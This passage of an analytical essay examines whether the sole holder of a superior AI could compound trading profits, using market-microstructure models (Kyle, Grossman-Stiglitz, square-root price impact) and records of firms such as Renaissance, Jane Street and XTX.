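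A sole holder could also protect itself from nervous clients by trading only its own money or by making clients commit theirs for years. *Hedge Funds, Signaling, and Optimal Lockup* estimates that such commitments reduce the problem but don't eliminate it. In its model, the average manager who opens a new fund still gives up 1.46 percentage points of return a year to build a reputation.

These precautions all slow a fund's growth. A fund that holds four dollars of assets for every dollar of its own can double its money when those assets rise by 25%, ignoring interest, whereas a fund that doesn't borrow needs its assets to rise by 100%. But the indebted fund loses everything if its assets fall by 25%. A sole holder in a hurry to become powerful would have a strong reason to take that risk. Aschenbrenner is apparently tempted to take it again, since Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational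 Awareness relaunch* (2026) reports that his plans for rebuilding the fund include a return to trading with borrowed money.

### Some price movements defeat any forecaster

The 60% in the drug example might be the best estimate anyone could make. Perhaps the officials haven't decided yet, and their decision will depend on a meeting that could go either way. Or the deciding evidence may be in patient records that only the company has. An AI can't infer the outcome from public documents that don't contain enough evidence, however long it thinks. It could steal the records, but then it would be profiting from a crime rather than a better forecast.

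Other traders' behaviour can be just as hard to predict. The professional traders in Shleifer and Vishny's model know exactly what the asset is worth, but they don't know whether noise traders will be even more pessimistic tomorrow, so they can't tell how far the price might fall before it returns to that value.

This kind of uncertainty makes the AI's profit smaller as well as riskier. If the AI knew the regulator's decision in advance, it could make $50 a share, either by buying before an approval or borrowing and selling shares before a rejection. With a 60% chance of approval, it can expect to make only $10 a share. Greater capability wouldn't raise that figure if 60% is already the best possible estimate.

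But a trader that can make many bets doesn't need to be certain about any one of them. Suppose the AI finds 100 companies like this one and divides its money equally among them. Its average return is 10%. It loses money only if fewer than 50 of the bets succeed, and the probability of that is about 2% if the regulator's decisions are independent.

However, the calculation assumes that the bets are independent. Asianet Newsable's *SNDK, MU, BE, NBIS Stocks Slip* reports that three companies, SanDisk, Micron and Bloom Energy, made up about 66% of Situational Awareness's portfolio. All three depended on spending on AI infrastructure, so owning them was not much safer than owning one. An AI could do better by finding pricing errors in unrelated industries and countries. Its profits would then depend on how many unrelated errors there are, and a financial panic could still make most of the prices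 fall together.

### New ideas spread

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, made a broader objection in a 2008 debate with Yudkowsky on the blog Overcoming Bias. He argued that economies grow through many modest innovations, which people sell, copy and leak to one another. He imagined a company called UberTool that claims to have found tools that are especially good at improving one another, and plans to keep them to itself until it has outgrown the rest of the world economy. Hanson thought investors should be very sceptical, because firms everywhere already use tools to make better tools, and UberTool would have to improve faster than all of them together.

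His example was Douglas Engelbart, who invented the computer mouse in the 1960s as part of a plan to make his team better at inventing. Engelbart's ideas proved extremely useful, but other people adopted them, and his team never came close to outgrowing everyone else.

Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's tools, such as the mouse, hadn't improved the most important part of the process, the human brains that did the thinking. An AI that redesigns itself can get better at designing, so each improvement can make the next one come sooner. If the first doubling of its ability takes a year and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, any number of doublings fits into two years. Yudkowsky also doubted that ideas would spread so easily between AI projects, because a component designed for one AI might not work in another with a different structure.

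Hanson's examples come from economies in which people did nearly all the inventing, so they can't rule out what Yudkowsky describes. But Yudkowsky's reply works only if an AI can improve itself and one project's AI stays ahead while other laboratories build self-improving AIs too.

A trading firm also reveals information in a way that a secretive laboratory doesn't, because its orders move prices. Rivals who watch those prices learn some of what the AI has concluded without building one as capable.

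## The case that wide access removes the advantage

A rival with the same AI would reach the holder's conclusions itself, without having to infer them from the holder's orders, and would compete for the same underpriced shares. People who favour wide access argue that this competition would leave little profit for anyone.

How small the advantage of holding the best AI becomes under wide access depends on the number of rivals and on whether their AI is equally good or slightly worse. Economists can calculate both effects with a model they have used since the 1980s.

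### What one informed trader can earn

*Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading* (Kyle, 1985) models the market for a single share. One trader knows what the share will be worth. Kyle calls this trader an insider, but the mathematics is the same if the knowledge comes from an AI's forecast. Noise traders buy and sell at random. Market makers see only the total of everyone's orders, and competition keeps their average profit at zero.

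The model uses these symbols:

- $v$ is the true value of the share. Before trading starts, everyone except the informed trader expects it to be $p_0$, with a standard deviation of $s$.
- $y$ is the number of shares that noise traders buy, minus the number they sell. It averages zero and has a standard deviation of $u$.
- $x$ is the number of shares that the informed trader buys. A negative number means selling.
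- $p$ is the price that the market makers set after they see the total, $x + y$.
- $\lambda$ is the price impact, meaning how many dollars the price rises for each extra share that people order.

Both $v$ and $y$ follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and neither affects the other. The market makers set the price

$$p = p_0 + \lambda (x + y).$$

The informed trader can't predict the noise orders, but they average zero, so an order of $x$ shares has an expected profit of

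$$x\,(v - p_0 - \lambda x).$$

The trader's profit is largest when $x = (v - p_0)/2\lambda$, an order that pushes the price halfway to the true value. A bigger order would earn less because every share in it would cost more.

The market makers know that the trader reasons this way. They choose $\lambda$ so that the price equals their best estimate of $v$ after seeing the total order. If the trader buys $\beta$ shares for every dollar of mispricing, so that $\beta = 1/2\lambda$, the standard formula for such an estimate gives

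$$\lambda = \frac{\beta s^2}{\beta^2 s^2 + u^2}.$$

Substituting for $\beta$ and solving gives $\lambda = s/2u$. The trader's expected profit is $s^2/4\lambda$, which simplifies to

$$\frac{us}{2}.$$

Suppose a share costs $50, $s$ is $2 and $u$ is 1 million shares. The price impact is then $1 per million shares. If the AI finds that the share is worth $52, its owner buys 1 million shares, the price rises to $51 on average, and the owner makes $1.00 million. The average profit over all the values the share might have had is also $1.00 million, and the noise traders lose the same amount.

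This round of trading halves the variance of the value for someone who sees only the new price. (Variance is the square of the standard deviation, a standard measure of uncertainty.) By this measure, that person has learned half of what the AI knew.

The trader's profit from this share, $us/2$, does not depend on its wealth. But if noise traders double their orders, the informed trader doubles its own and earns twice as much, while the price stays exactly as accurate.

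The result also assumes that the market makers know how much the informed trader knows. If they thought $s$ was only $1, they would set the price impact at 50 cents per million shares, and the AI's owner would make $2.00 million.

### What happens when rivals have the same forecast

Boco, Germain and Rousseau (2014), in *Heterogeneous Beliefs and Imperfect Competition in Sequential Auction Markets*, extend Kyle's model to any number $N$ of informed traders. If all of them know the true value, each expects the others to push the price towards it as well, and the best order for each is

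$$x_i = \frac{v - p_0}{(N+1)\lambda}, \qquad \text{where} \quad \lambda = \frac{s}{u}\cdot\frac{\sqrt{N}}{N+1}.$$

Together they earn $us\sqrt{N}/(N+1)$, and they leave $1/(N+1)$ of the variance. With $N = 1$, these are Kyle's results again.

To see why competition costs them money, suppose that two firms with the AI agree to buy 500,000 shares each at the original price impact. The price rises to $51, and each firm makes $500,000. But either firm could break the agreement and buy 750,000. The price would then rise to $51.25, and the firm that cheated would make $562,500 while the other made $375,000. Both firms can work this out, so both buy more. They end up with about 707,000 shares each, at a price of $51.33, and each makes about $471,000. (Trading programs that learned to hold back together would avoid this loss.)

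| Traders with the AI | Earned together | Earned by each | Variance left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1.00 million | $1.00 million | 50% |
| 2 | $0.94 million | $471,000 | 33% |
| 10 | $0.575 million | $57,500 | 9% |
| 100 | $0.198 million | $1,980 | 1% |

When the first rival enters, the sole holder loses more than half of its profit, but the noise traders hardly benefit and still lose $0.94 million. As more rivals enter, each trader's profit falls much faster than their combined profit. With 100 competing traders, each makes about a five-hundredth of what the sole holder made, and noise traders still lose a fifth of what they lost to the sole holder.

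Wide access would probably do more than this, since market makers could use the AI too. In Kyle's model, market makers have to guess the share's value from the orders they receive. If they ran the same AI, they would quote about $52 from the start, and nobody could profit from knowing that the share was worth $52.

### Why identical rivals race

Real traders can come back a minute later and buy more, so Kyle also divides the trading day into many rounds, with the same total amount of noise trading spread over them. A lone informed trader then buys a little in every round, because a large order in the morning would reveal information it could have used in the afternoon. As the rounds become more frequent, its expected profit approaches $us$, or $2.00 million in the example, exactly double what it could make in a single round.

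Half of this comes from buying in small parcels as the price rises, so that the early shares cost less than the late ones. The other half comes from noise traders, who keep pushing the price away from the asset's value, giving the informed trader new chances to correct it. The informed trader reveals its information at a constant rate, so the price has absorbed a quarter of the variance a quarter of the way through the day and all of it by the end.

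A trader with an identical rival can't be this patient, because the rival will buy whatever the trader leaves. *Long-Lived Private Information and Imperfect Competition* (Holden and Subrahmanyam, 1992) proves that traders with the same information compete so aggressively that their trades reveal most of it very early. In the limit, as the time between trading rounds shrinks to zero, their trades reveal all of it immediately.

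Two traders are enough to start this race. In the example, if the day has 100 rounds, each early round of trading by two traders who know the value reveals about 47% of what is still hidden. After five rounds, about 4% of the original variance is still hidden, compared with 95% for a lone trader who could trade continuously. Together, the two rivals make about $370,000 over the day. With 10,000 rounds, they make about $37,000, while a lone trader's profit stays close to $2.00 million.

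A second trader removes about 98% of the total gain over 10,000 rounds, compared with 6% in a single round, which is much stronger support for wide access.

Vives (2009), in *Information and Learning in Markets*, adds that rivals who dislike risk reveal their information even faster, because they want to trade before the price can move unpredictably.

But a sole holder doesn't always trade slowly. Kyle's informed trader learns one fact at the start of the day, whereas an AI that reads the news would keep learning more. Vives describes a model by Chau and Vayanos in which a lone trader receives new information about a company's growth in every period. Waiting is costly in this model because old information can leak or go out of date, and trading slowly doesn't reduce the price impact. As trading becomes more frequent, the trader reveals its information faster, and prices become almost perfectly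 accurate. Accurate prices therefore don't prove that several traders have the best AI.

Governments could also reduce a sole holder's profit without giving anybody else the AI. American law already requires company insiders to report their trades in their company's shares. Vives describes how Huddart, Hughes and Levine extend Kyle's model with a similar rule, requiring the informed trader to disclose each order before the next round. If the trader traded as before, its first disclosure would reveal the true value, so it adds random purchases and sales to its orders in every round but the last. In the first of 100 rounds, the variance of these random trades is 99 times that of the trades based on its information. In the example, its expected profit for the whole day is $1.00 million however many rounds there are. Disclosure therefore halves the profit the sole holder could make by trading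 continuously in secret, whereas a single identical rival would eliminate nearly all of it.

### What happens when the AIs disagree

Traders with equally good AI might still reach different forecasts. One fund may give its AI satellite photographs of car parks, and another may give it credit card records. Boco and colleagues model this by giving each trader a forecast with its own random error. If each forecast explains a fraction $r$ of the variance in the share's value, a single round of trading earns the traders

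$$us\,\frac{\sqrt{Nr}}{2 + (N-1)r}$$

together. The table compares ten traders with perfect forecasts, ten whose forecasts explain half of the variance but all contain the same error, and ten whose forecasts are equally accurate but contain unrelated errors.

| Ten traders' forecasts | Earned together | Variance left |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | $0.575 million | 9% |
| Explain half, same error | $0.41 million | 55% |
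| Explain half, unrelated errors | $0.69 million | 23% |

Ten copies of an imperfect AI know no more than one copy. They compete away most of the profit from what they know, and the price can't reflect what they all miss. When the traders' errors are unrelated, they partly cancel out in the total order, so the market makers learn more from it. The traders also earn more, because each one knows something that the others don't. They even earn more than ten traders with perfect forecasts. Boco and colleagues find that this can happen whenever competition is strong enough, although too much error always reduces profits.

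Differences between forecasts matter even more when trading is repeated. Foster and Viswanathan (1996), in *Strategic Trading When Agents Forecast the Forecasts of Others*, model traders who compete for profits and learn about one another's forecasts from the orders they see. Suppose one fund's AI values a share at $54 and another's values it at $50. Their trades soon bring the price to about $52, which the first fund thinks is too cheap and the second thinks is too expensive. Each would like to know why the other disagrees, but the other fund would learn more from a large order than the market makers would. Both funds therefore trade cautiously and hope the other will reveal its information first. Economists call this a *waiting game*, and the race between identical traders a *rat race*.

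When informed traders hold back, each waiting for the others to trade, prices can become less accurate than they would be under a monopoly. Back, Cao and Willard (2000), in *Imperfect Competition among Informed Traders*, prove this for a market with continuous trading and forecasts that are similar but not identical. From some moment until the end of trading, the price reflects less of the traders' information than it would if one trader held all of it. Competition still makes prices more accurate early on, when most of the money is at stake.

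Boco and colleagues find a simpler pattern when the errors are independent. With small errors, the traders race all day. With larger ones, they wait first and race only near the end, and with very large ones they never race.

Boco and colleagues cite two 2007 studies that offer some evidence about which of these models fits human traders. Ellison and Mullin found that information entered prices gradually, as it does with Kyle's lone trader. Cho looked at share prices before companies announced their earnings and found a better fit with Foster and Viswanathan's model of differing forecasts. Neither study found that prices adjusted at once, as they would with identical traders. But many copies of one AI might have identical information, which human analysts rarely have.

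The effect of wide access therefore depends on whether traders use the same models and data. If hundreds of funds rent the same model and give it the same company filings, they will make nearly identical forecasts and compete away almost all of the profit from those filings. If each fund adds private data or trains its own model, prices will probably still become more accurate than they are now, but the funds will keep some of their profits for longer.

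### What happens when the shared AI is slightly worse

A developer could give everyone access to a good AI and keep a better one for itself. Suppose so many traders use the public AI that a stock's price fully reflects the AI's forecasts, which explain 75% of the variance in the stock's value. Suppose also that the developer's private AI predicts that value exactly.

The rest of the market is now uncertain only about the remaining 25%. Standard deviation is the square root of variance, so it falls by half, from $2 to $1. In a single round, the developer expects to make

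$$\frac{1{,}000{,}000 \times \$1}{2} = \$0.50 \text{ million}.$$

Access to an AI that explains three quarters of the variance therefore only halves the leader's profit. In general, if the shared AI explains a fraction $R$ of the variance, the leader keeps $\sqrt{1-R}$ of its original profit.

| Variance explained by the shared AI | Leader's profit |
|---|---|
| None | $1.00 million |
| 50% | $0.71 million |
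| 75% | $0.50 million |
| 90% | $0.32 million |
| 99% | $0.10 million |

The shared AI has to explain 99% of the variance in what the leader knows to take away nine tenths of the leader's profit. This is because the leader's profit is proportional to the typical size of the remaining pricing errors, and removing 99% of the variance leaves errors that are typically a tenth as large.

With repeated trading, one equal rival becomes far more damaging to the leader than millions of users of a slightly worse AI. The leader could make $2.00 million alone, and would still make $1.00 million if everybody else had the 75% version. But if one other firm had an identical copy of the best AI, the two together would make only about $37,000 over 10,000 rounds.

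The gap matters less if nobody can predict the value exactly. Suppose the leader's AI explains 80% of the variance, because the other 20% depends on events that no forecaster can foresee. Without a shared AI, the leader would make $0.89 million in a single round. If a shared AI explains 75%, the leader's AI explains only another 5%, and the leader's profit falls to about $0.22 million. A shared AI can remove most of the leader's gain if both AIs are close to the limit of what anyone could know. But if the leader's AI can predict things that the shared one can't predict at all, the leader can still make a lot of money.

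Besides making prices more accurate, users of the shared AI could watch the market for signs of what the better AI knows. Foster and Viswanathan's *Strategic Trading with Asymmetrically Informed Traders and Long-Lived Information* models two traders, one of whom knows everything the other knows and more. Vives explains that the better-informed trader tries to limit what the other can learn from its orders. In rare cases, when its private information points strongly in the opposite direction from what they both know, it may trade against its own forecast to mislead the other.

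### Who would pay to make prices accurate

If competition removed the whole gain, nobody would have a reason to run the AI. *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (Grossman and Stiglitz, 1980) makes this objection to the idea of perfectly efficient prices. If prices already reflected everything that research could discover, a trader who paid for research would do no better than one who just looked at the price, so nobody would pay for it and the situation couldn't last. But if nobody did research, prices would contain no information, and one trader who paid for some could make a large profit, so that situation couldn't last either.

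In their solution, prices remain slightly wrong. Some traders pay for information, and noise keeps the rest from inferring all of it from the price. If the informed traders do better even after paying for their research, more people buy information, prices become more accurate, and the advantage shrinks. This continues until the gain from being informed just covers its cost.

The same thing happens in Kyle's model if using the AI costs money. Suppose it costs $57,500 to have the AI analyse the company in the example. Ten traders will do so, and all of them will break even. If an eleventh joined them, they would all lose money. If the cost falls to $1,980, 100 traders will use the AI and break even, and the variance left falls from 9% to 1%. The noise traders' losses fall from $0.575 million to $0.198 million.

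Grossman and Stiglitz derive how inaccurate prices have to remain. In their model, traders can pay to learn one part of a share's return, while nobody can learn the rest. As long as some traders pay and others don't, the fraction of the learnable part that prices fail to reflect is

$$\frac{e^{2ac} - 1}{n}.$$

Here $c$ is the cost of the information, $a$ measures how much traders dislike risk, and $n$ is the variance of the part they can learn divided by the variance of the part they can't. Suppose that the two parts vary equally, so $n = 1$, and that each trader would pay about $5,000 to avoid a coin toss for $100,000, which makes $a$ one millionth per dollar. If the research costs $100,000, about 22% of what traders could learn is missing from prices. If AI cuts the cost to $10,000, the missing share falls to 2%, and at $1,000 it falls to 0.2%.

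The amount of noise trading doesn't appear in this formula because more noise has two effects that cancel exactly. It makes prices harder to read, but that makes information more valuable, so more traders buy information and their orders make prices easier to read again. In this model, the cost of research matters much more than the number of people who trade at random.

As the cost of information approaches zero, nearly everyone becomes informed. Grossman and Stiglitz point out that people then agree about what a share is worth and have less reason to trade. If everyone had a free, perfect AI, a trader would seldom find anyone willing to take the other side of a bet. In their model, a market without noise would have no stable outcome.

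All traders in this model can buy the same information at the same cost, which is close to wide access. A sole holder would get information much more cheaply than anyone else, which could lead others to stop doing research. *Insider trading and the efficiency of stock prices* (Fishman and Hagerty, 1992) shows that a better-informed insider can make prices less accurate, because other traders expect to lose to it and stop gathering information. An analyst who correctly predicts a company's sales earns less from that work if an AI has already bought the shares. A sole holder's trades might therefore make prices reflect what it knows while discouraging people from finding out things that its AI doesn't know.

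Grossman and Stiglitz's model also assumes that information is true, if incomplete. CFA Institute argues that AI weakens this assumption. An AI can test huge numbers of patterns at almost no cost, and some will fit past prices by chance. If many funds trade on the same false pattern, their own orders can make it seem to work for a while. The main cost may then be that of checking whether a pattern is real, which AI might not reduce nearly as much.

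CFA Institute expects AI to widen access to basic analysis while increasing the advantage of firms with their own models, exclusive data and the fastest trading systems. Most traders would then have something like the 75% version, and a few firms would know part of the rest. If those firms all knew the same part, they would quickly compete away the profit from it. But exclusive data differs from firm to firm, so they would be more likely to play a waiting game and keep some of their gains.

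## How much money a superior trader could take from markets

Kyle's model, which ties an informed trader's profit to the orders of noise traders, assumes that doubling the size of an order doubles its effect on the price. In real markets, an order usually has to be about four times as large to have twice the effect. Large orders are therefore cheaper than Kyle's model predicts, which makes it more plausible that a sole holder could keep reinvesting its profits. Measurements of real orders and the records of the best traders give some idea of how far that reinvestment could go.

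### The square-root law

Large traders usually split a purchase into many small orders. Suppose that all the orders in one purchase add up to $Q$ shares, that everyone together trades $V$ shares that day, and that $\sigma$ is the share's daily volatility, meaning the typical size of its daily price movement. Between the first small order and the last, the price rises on average by about

$$Y\sigma\sqrt{\frac{Q}{V}},$$

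where $Y$ is a constant not far from 1. Traders call this the *square-root law*. If a share's price typically moves 2% a day, buying 1% of the day's volume raises the price by about 0.2%, and buying 4% raises it by about 0.4%.

The best evidence comes from Japan. Sato and Kanazawa (2024), in *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?*, followed every account on the Tokyo Stock Exchange from 2012 to 2019 and estimated the law's exponent separately for each heavily traded stock. An exponent of 1 would give Kyle's straight line, and 0.5 gives a square root. The 2,299 estimates averaged 0.489. They varied slightly between stocks, but hardly more than in simulated data that obeyed the law exactly.

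Other markets give similar results. In *The Cost of Misspecifying Price Impact* (2023), Hey, Bouchaud and colleagues found an exponent of 0.48 in about 190,000 futures orders from Capital Fund Management, a French investment firm where some of them work. *Market Impact* (2019) found 0.53 and 0.56 for two kinds of options trade. *Anomalous price impact and the critical nature of liquidity in financial markets* (2011) reports that the law held both in the mid-1990s, when human market makers set prices, and after electronic trading replaced them. It might also hold after much better AI arrives, but nobody can test that yet.

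In *The "double" square-root law*, Maitrier, Loeper and colleagues (2025) shuffled the traders' identities in the Tokyo data, combining unrelated traders' orders into artificial large purchases. The price impact of these purchases followed the same square-root law as that of the real ones. Maitrier and colleagues conclude that impact is mostly mechanical and has little to do with what the buyer knows. If so, the AI's orders would move prices even if no one suspected that an AI had sent them.

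Trading slowly wouldn't help much either. *On Bonart's interpretation of the Square-Root Impact Law* (Bouchaud, Mastromatteo and Tóth, 2026) compares two orders of the same size, one making up 0.1% of trading while it lasts and the other 1%. The slower order takes ten times as long but moves the price by essentially the same amount. In Kyle's model, by contrast, the lone trader doubles its profit by spreading its orders over the day. Researchers still dispute why real markets behave differently from the model.

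*Co-impact* (Bucci, Mastromatteo and colleagues, 2018) studied 7.7 million orders from American institutions and found that the square-root law worked fairly well for orders between 0.1% and 10% of a day's volume. Above 10%, the measured impact levelled off or even fell. Bucci and colleagues think these largest orders cost more than they appear to, because traders probably buy more when the price happens to be falling. Zarinelli, Treccani and colleagues (2014), in *Beyond the square root*, argue that a logarithm fits better than a square root over a wider range of sizes. The two curves are close for ordinary orders, but a very rich trader would want to place far larger ones, about which the data provide little evidence.

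### What one good forecast is worth

A simple model shows what the law implies for profits. Suppose that the AI expects a share to return $\alpha$ more than its risk deserves, and buys a fraction $f$ of the day's volume. Assume that impact raises the average price it pays by $\sigma\sqrt{f}$. If $V$ is now the day's volume in dollars, the profit is

$$fV\left(\alpha - \sigma\sqrt{f}\right).$$

The profit is largest when $f = (2\alpha/3\sigma)^2$. The trader then loses two thirds of its edge to price impact and keeps one third, a division that Hey and colleagues also derive. Substituting this value of $f$ gives a profit of

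$$\frac{4\alpha^3 V}{27\sigma^2}.$$

Take a share with a daily volatility of 2% and $1 billion of daily trading.

| Edge | Best order, as share of daily volume | Kept after impact | Profit | Order that earns nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 2.8% | 0.17% | $46,000 | 6% |
| 1% | 11% | 0.33% | $370,000 | 25% |
| 2% | 44% | 0.67% | $2.96 million | 100% |

Doubling the edge multiplies the profit by eight, because the trader keeps twice as much of each dollar and can invest four times as many dollars. A trader with much better forecasts than everyone else can therefore earn a great deal, even though one with slightly better forecasts earns almost nothing. But the 2% edge requires an order equal to 44% of the day's volume, far beyond the range in which anyone has tested the law.

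As in Kyle's model, being richer doesn't help. With a 1% edge, a trader that orders more than $250 million of the share loses money despite a correct forecast. Similarly, *Bridging the Reality Gap in Limit Order Book Simulation* (2026) found that a simulated trader with a signal that predicted prices made no more profit, or made less, once it held more than a certain amount.

Overestimating its edge would also cost a trader money. If it believed its edge was 2% when it was really 1%, it would buy $444 million of the share and lose about $1.5 million.

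The model is rough. Early purchases cost less than late ones, so the average cost is lower than the final impact, and *The Inelastic Market Hypothesis* (2021) puts $Y$ at about 0.5 for American shares. Together, these two corrections would cut the cost of buying to a third of the model's figure. But the model also leaves out the cost of selling the shares. If selling cost as much as buying, the best order with a 1% edge would shrink to 2.8% of volume and the profit to about $93,000. Even with no impact at all, an order for 10% of the day's volume, the most that the evidence covers well, would make at most $1 million from a 1% edge.

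Now suppose that the AI found a new 1% edge every day in every share of a market with $1 trillion of daily trading. The model gives a profit of $370 million a day, or about $93 billion over a year of 252 trading days. The AI's forecasts would have to be extraordinarily accurate, explaining a quarter of the variance in every share's daily price movements. With an edge of 0.1%, the profit would be only $93 million a year, so a tenfold error in the edge changes the estimate by a factor of a thousand. Estimating how much a superhuman trader could earn therefore requires knowing how much of tomorrow's price movement is predictable today.

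### The best records so far

The Medallion fund, run by the American firm Renaissance Technologies, has the most impressive long record. Gregory Zuckerman revealed its results in his 2019 book about the firm's founder, Jim Simons. Medallion returned an average of 66% a year before fees from 1988 to 2018, with no losing years, according to Institutional Investor's *Famed Medallion Fund Stretches Explanation to the Limit Professor Claims*. Renaissance at one time charged fees of 5% of assets and 44% of profits, according to Crossing Wall Street's *The Medallion Fund*. After fees, the return was 39.2% a year, according to The 7 Circles' *Renaissance*, which summarizes a paper on the fund by the finance professor Bradford Cornell.

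Before fees, $100 invested in Medallion in 1988 would have grown to $398.7 million. At that rate, $1 million would have become about $4 trillion, enough to buy a large part of the American stock market. But the whole fund was worth $10 billion, according to the Wall Street Journal headline *Renaissances $10 Billion Medallion Fund Gains 24% Year to Date*. Renaissance had bought out Medallion's outside investors by 2005, and The 7 Circles notes that large annual payouts seem to keep the fund at a constant size.

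The owners of one of the most profitable strategies on record regularly withdraw their profits, which is the clearest real evidence against endless compounding. If they could have earned another 66% on that money, they would presumably have left it in. A $10 billion fund that earns 66% makes $6.6 billion a year, a fortune for its employees, but its profits don't grow exponentially if it can't reinvest them.

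Renaissance also manages larger funds for outside clients, and these have done worse. In 2016 two of them returned 21.5% and 10.7%, while Medallion returned 25% after its much higher fees, in what Morningstar's *Medallion Fund Is Like No Other* (2020) calls a relatively slow year. Institutional Investor's *The Famed Medallion Fund Is Crushing It* reported that Cornell described the outside funds' returns as "relatively mundane". We would expect this gap if Medallion's best trades couldn't absorb more money. But Renaissance also has an obvious reason to reserve its best trades for its own employees, so the comparison probably exaggerates how quickly the returns to skill shrink as a fund grows.

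Some trading firms now earn far more than Medallion. Jane Street, an American market maker, had net trading revenue of $39.6 billion in 2025, according to VCCircle's *Jane Street's $40 bn trading revenue tops rivals* (2026). It made more than $40 billion in the first seven months of 2026, despite a $15 billion loss in July that came partly from its exposure to Situational Awareness, according to IBTimes UK's *Jane Street Still on Record Pace After $15 Billion July Loss*. Citadel Securities, a rival, had a record $12.2 billion of trading revenue in 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Citadel Securities Nets Record $12 Billion Trading Haul* (2026). Hedgeweek's *Citadel Securities posts record $7.3bn trading revenue* reports that it had trading revenue of $7.3 billion and net income of $3.3 billion in the second quarter of 2026.

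XTX Markets is the closest of these firms to the imagined sole holder. It forecasts prices with machine-learning models trained on tens of thousands of specialised chips. Its revenue rose 44% in 2025 to just under £4 billion, with a profit of £1.7 billion and fewer than 200 full-time staff, according to City AM's *Alex Gerko’s XTX paid more than £500m in corporation tax in 2025*. *The Russians are coming and going* (Carr, 2026) reports that XTX forecasts the prices of more than 50,000 financial instruments and trades around $250 billion a day. Its revenue is therefore less than one cent for every $100 traded, and it earns billions by repeating these tiny gains across a very large number of markets.

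These results weaken the case for treating Medallion's size as a limit for every trader. Jane Street's 2025 revenue was about six times what a $10 billion fund would make at Medallion's average return, and it is still growing. But not all of that revenue comes from better forecasts. Market makers are also paid for standing ready to trade and for carrying risk, and part of Jane Street's income in early 2026 came from gains on its stakes in AI companies such as Anthropic and CoreWeave.

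### How much there is to take

Jane Street, Citadel Securities and XTX together took in roughly $57 billion in 2025. A far better trader could compete for that money and also take money that these firms don't capture, so it helps to look at who loses money in trading.

*Just How Much Do Individual Investors Lose by Trading?* (Barber, Lee, Liu and Odean, 2009) used records of every trade in Taiwan from 1995 to 1999 and found that trading cost individual investors 3.8 percentage points of return a year. About two thirds of this went on commissions and taxes, and the remaining 1.3 points or so went to other traders. If people who traded the same way owned $10 trillion of shares, they would lose about $130 billion a year to better traders. Taiwan's individual investors traded unusually often in those years, so this rate is probably too high for most countries.

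In *The Cost of Active Investing* (2008), Kenneth French added up what investors in American shares paid in fees and trading costs, and subtracted what they would have paid if they had all simply held the market. The difference averaged 0.67% of the market's value a year from 1980 to 2006. The world's listed shares were worth about $127 trillion at the end of 2024, according to SIFMA, a trade association for American securities firms, and 0.67% of that would be about $850 billion a year.

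Most of the money in French's figure goes to fund managers, analysts and brokers, and the AI can't collect another fund's management fee by trading shares better. The percentage has also probably fallen since 2006 as low-cost index funds have spread. The figure is more useful as evidence that investors will give up a lot of money every year without leaving the market.

Some of the pool goes to whoever is fastest. When news changes a share's value, several firms may rush to trade at the old price before other traders can cancel their orders at that price. Exchanges usually publish only the successful orders, so Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (2022), obtained London Stock Exchange records that also included failed attempts. They found about one race a minute in each of the largest British companies' shares. Races most often lasted 5 to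 10 millionths of a second, and six firms accounted for more than 80% of the wins and losses. Each race was worth very little, but they estimated the total at about $5 billion a year across share markets worldwide.

A trader that won all these races would therefore make less than Citadel Securities earned in the second quarter of 2026. The Wall Street Journal's *The Billionaire Math Geek Who Turned AI Into a Money-Printing Machine* reports that physics now prevents trading firms from getting meaningfully faster, so they are spending on computing power instead. XTX is building data centres in Finland for more than $1 billion, and Jane Street has signed a $6 billion deal for computing capacity.

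These estimates overlap because some of what investors like those in Taiwan lose becomes Jane Street's revenue, so adding them would count some money twice. Between $50 billion and a few hundred billion dollars a year seems a reasonable guess for the total pool, given how trading works today. A sole holder who could take $100 billion of it every year would need ten years to make a trillion dollars.

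Turnover is a poor guide to how much a superior trader could win. If two banks exchange a $100 million bond at a fair price, they add $100 million to turnover, but neither has lost anything that a better forecaster could have won. The pool can therefore be small compared with the amounts that change hands. At $100 billion a year, it is about 0.08% of the value of the world's listed shares, while Tradeweb, a single electronic trading platform, handled an average of $3.0 trillion a day in the second quarter of 2026, according to Markets Media's *Tradeweb Reports $3tr ADV for Second Quarter* (2026).

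### What could raise the limit

A sole holder could trade in more markets than any human firm does. Profits from unrelated pricing errors add up, so a trader that finds a thousand equally profitable ones makes a thousand times as much as it would from one, without moving any single price further. If one of its strategies calls for buying a share while another calls for selling it, the trader can cancel the two orders against each other and avoid moving the price. *Factor Models for Alpha Streams* (2014) shows that capacity rises as a trader has to buy and sell less often. However, XTX already covers more than 50,000 instruments, so a newcomer would have limited room to multiply the number of markets and would mostly need larger edges in the same ones.

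Larger edges are easier to find over longer periods, because prices have more time to move. Suppose the AI correctly expects the share in the earlier example to beat the market by 10% over the next year. The edge is ten times as large, so the modelled profit is a thousand times as large, about $370 million. The most profitable order is $11.1 billion, equal to eleven days of all trading in the share. A trader that kept to 10% of each day's trading would need over five months to buy that much. Studies of price impact mostly cover orders that took a day or less, so the $370 million figure is only an illustration.

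A trader using the longer forecast makes much more money, but at a lower rate of return. After price impact, the $11.1 billion earns 3.3% for the year. Investing a tenth as much would earn 7.9%, but only $88 million. A small fund that kept a 0.33% gain every trading day and reinvested it would more than double in a year. A trader can therefore grow a small amount of money quickly or a large amount slowly, but the compounding argument depends on growing a large amount quickly.

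The trader could also buy private assets, such as land, buildings and unlisted companies. Fewer people study them, and there is no public price for a buyer's orders to push up. An AI could also be better than anyone else at judging which start-ups will succeed. Jane Street's gains on Anthropic show that a trading firm can profit from such investments. But the owner of a private company often knows more about it than any outsider can, and can refuse to sell. The buyer may also have to wait years to sell the asset, and can't reinvest the profit until then.

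The largest possible gains come from foreseeing a change in the whole economy. Suppose that shares worth $10 trillion are about to double in value because of a new technology, and only the AI's owner realises this. The owner buys 1% of them, paying 10% above the current price because its own orders raise the price. It spends $110 billion on shares that will be worth $200 billion, making a profit of $90 billion. This could be more than it would make in a year of trading against noise traders, because it gains from new wealth as well as from other traders' losses.

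The owner of the best AI might be unusually well placed to make such a forecast, since it would know first what its AI could do and which industries that would change. But it would need $110 billion to start, either its own or borrowed. If it borrows, it also has to be right about the timing, as Aschenbrenner found when his fund lost 67% in July 2026. And the chance to make a forecast this large is rare. To keep compounding, the owner would need to find, every month, roughly another $10 trillion of shares that were about to double, which it couldn't expect to do.

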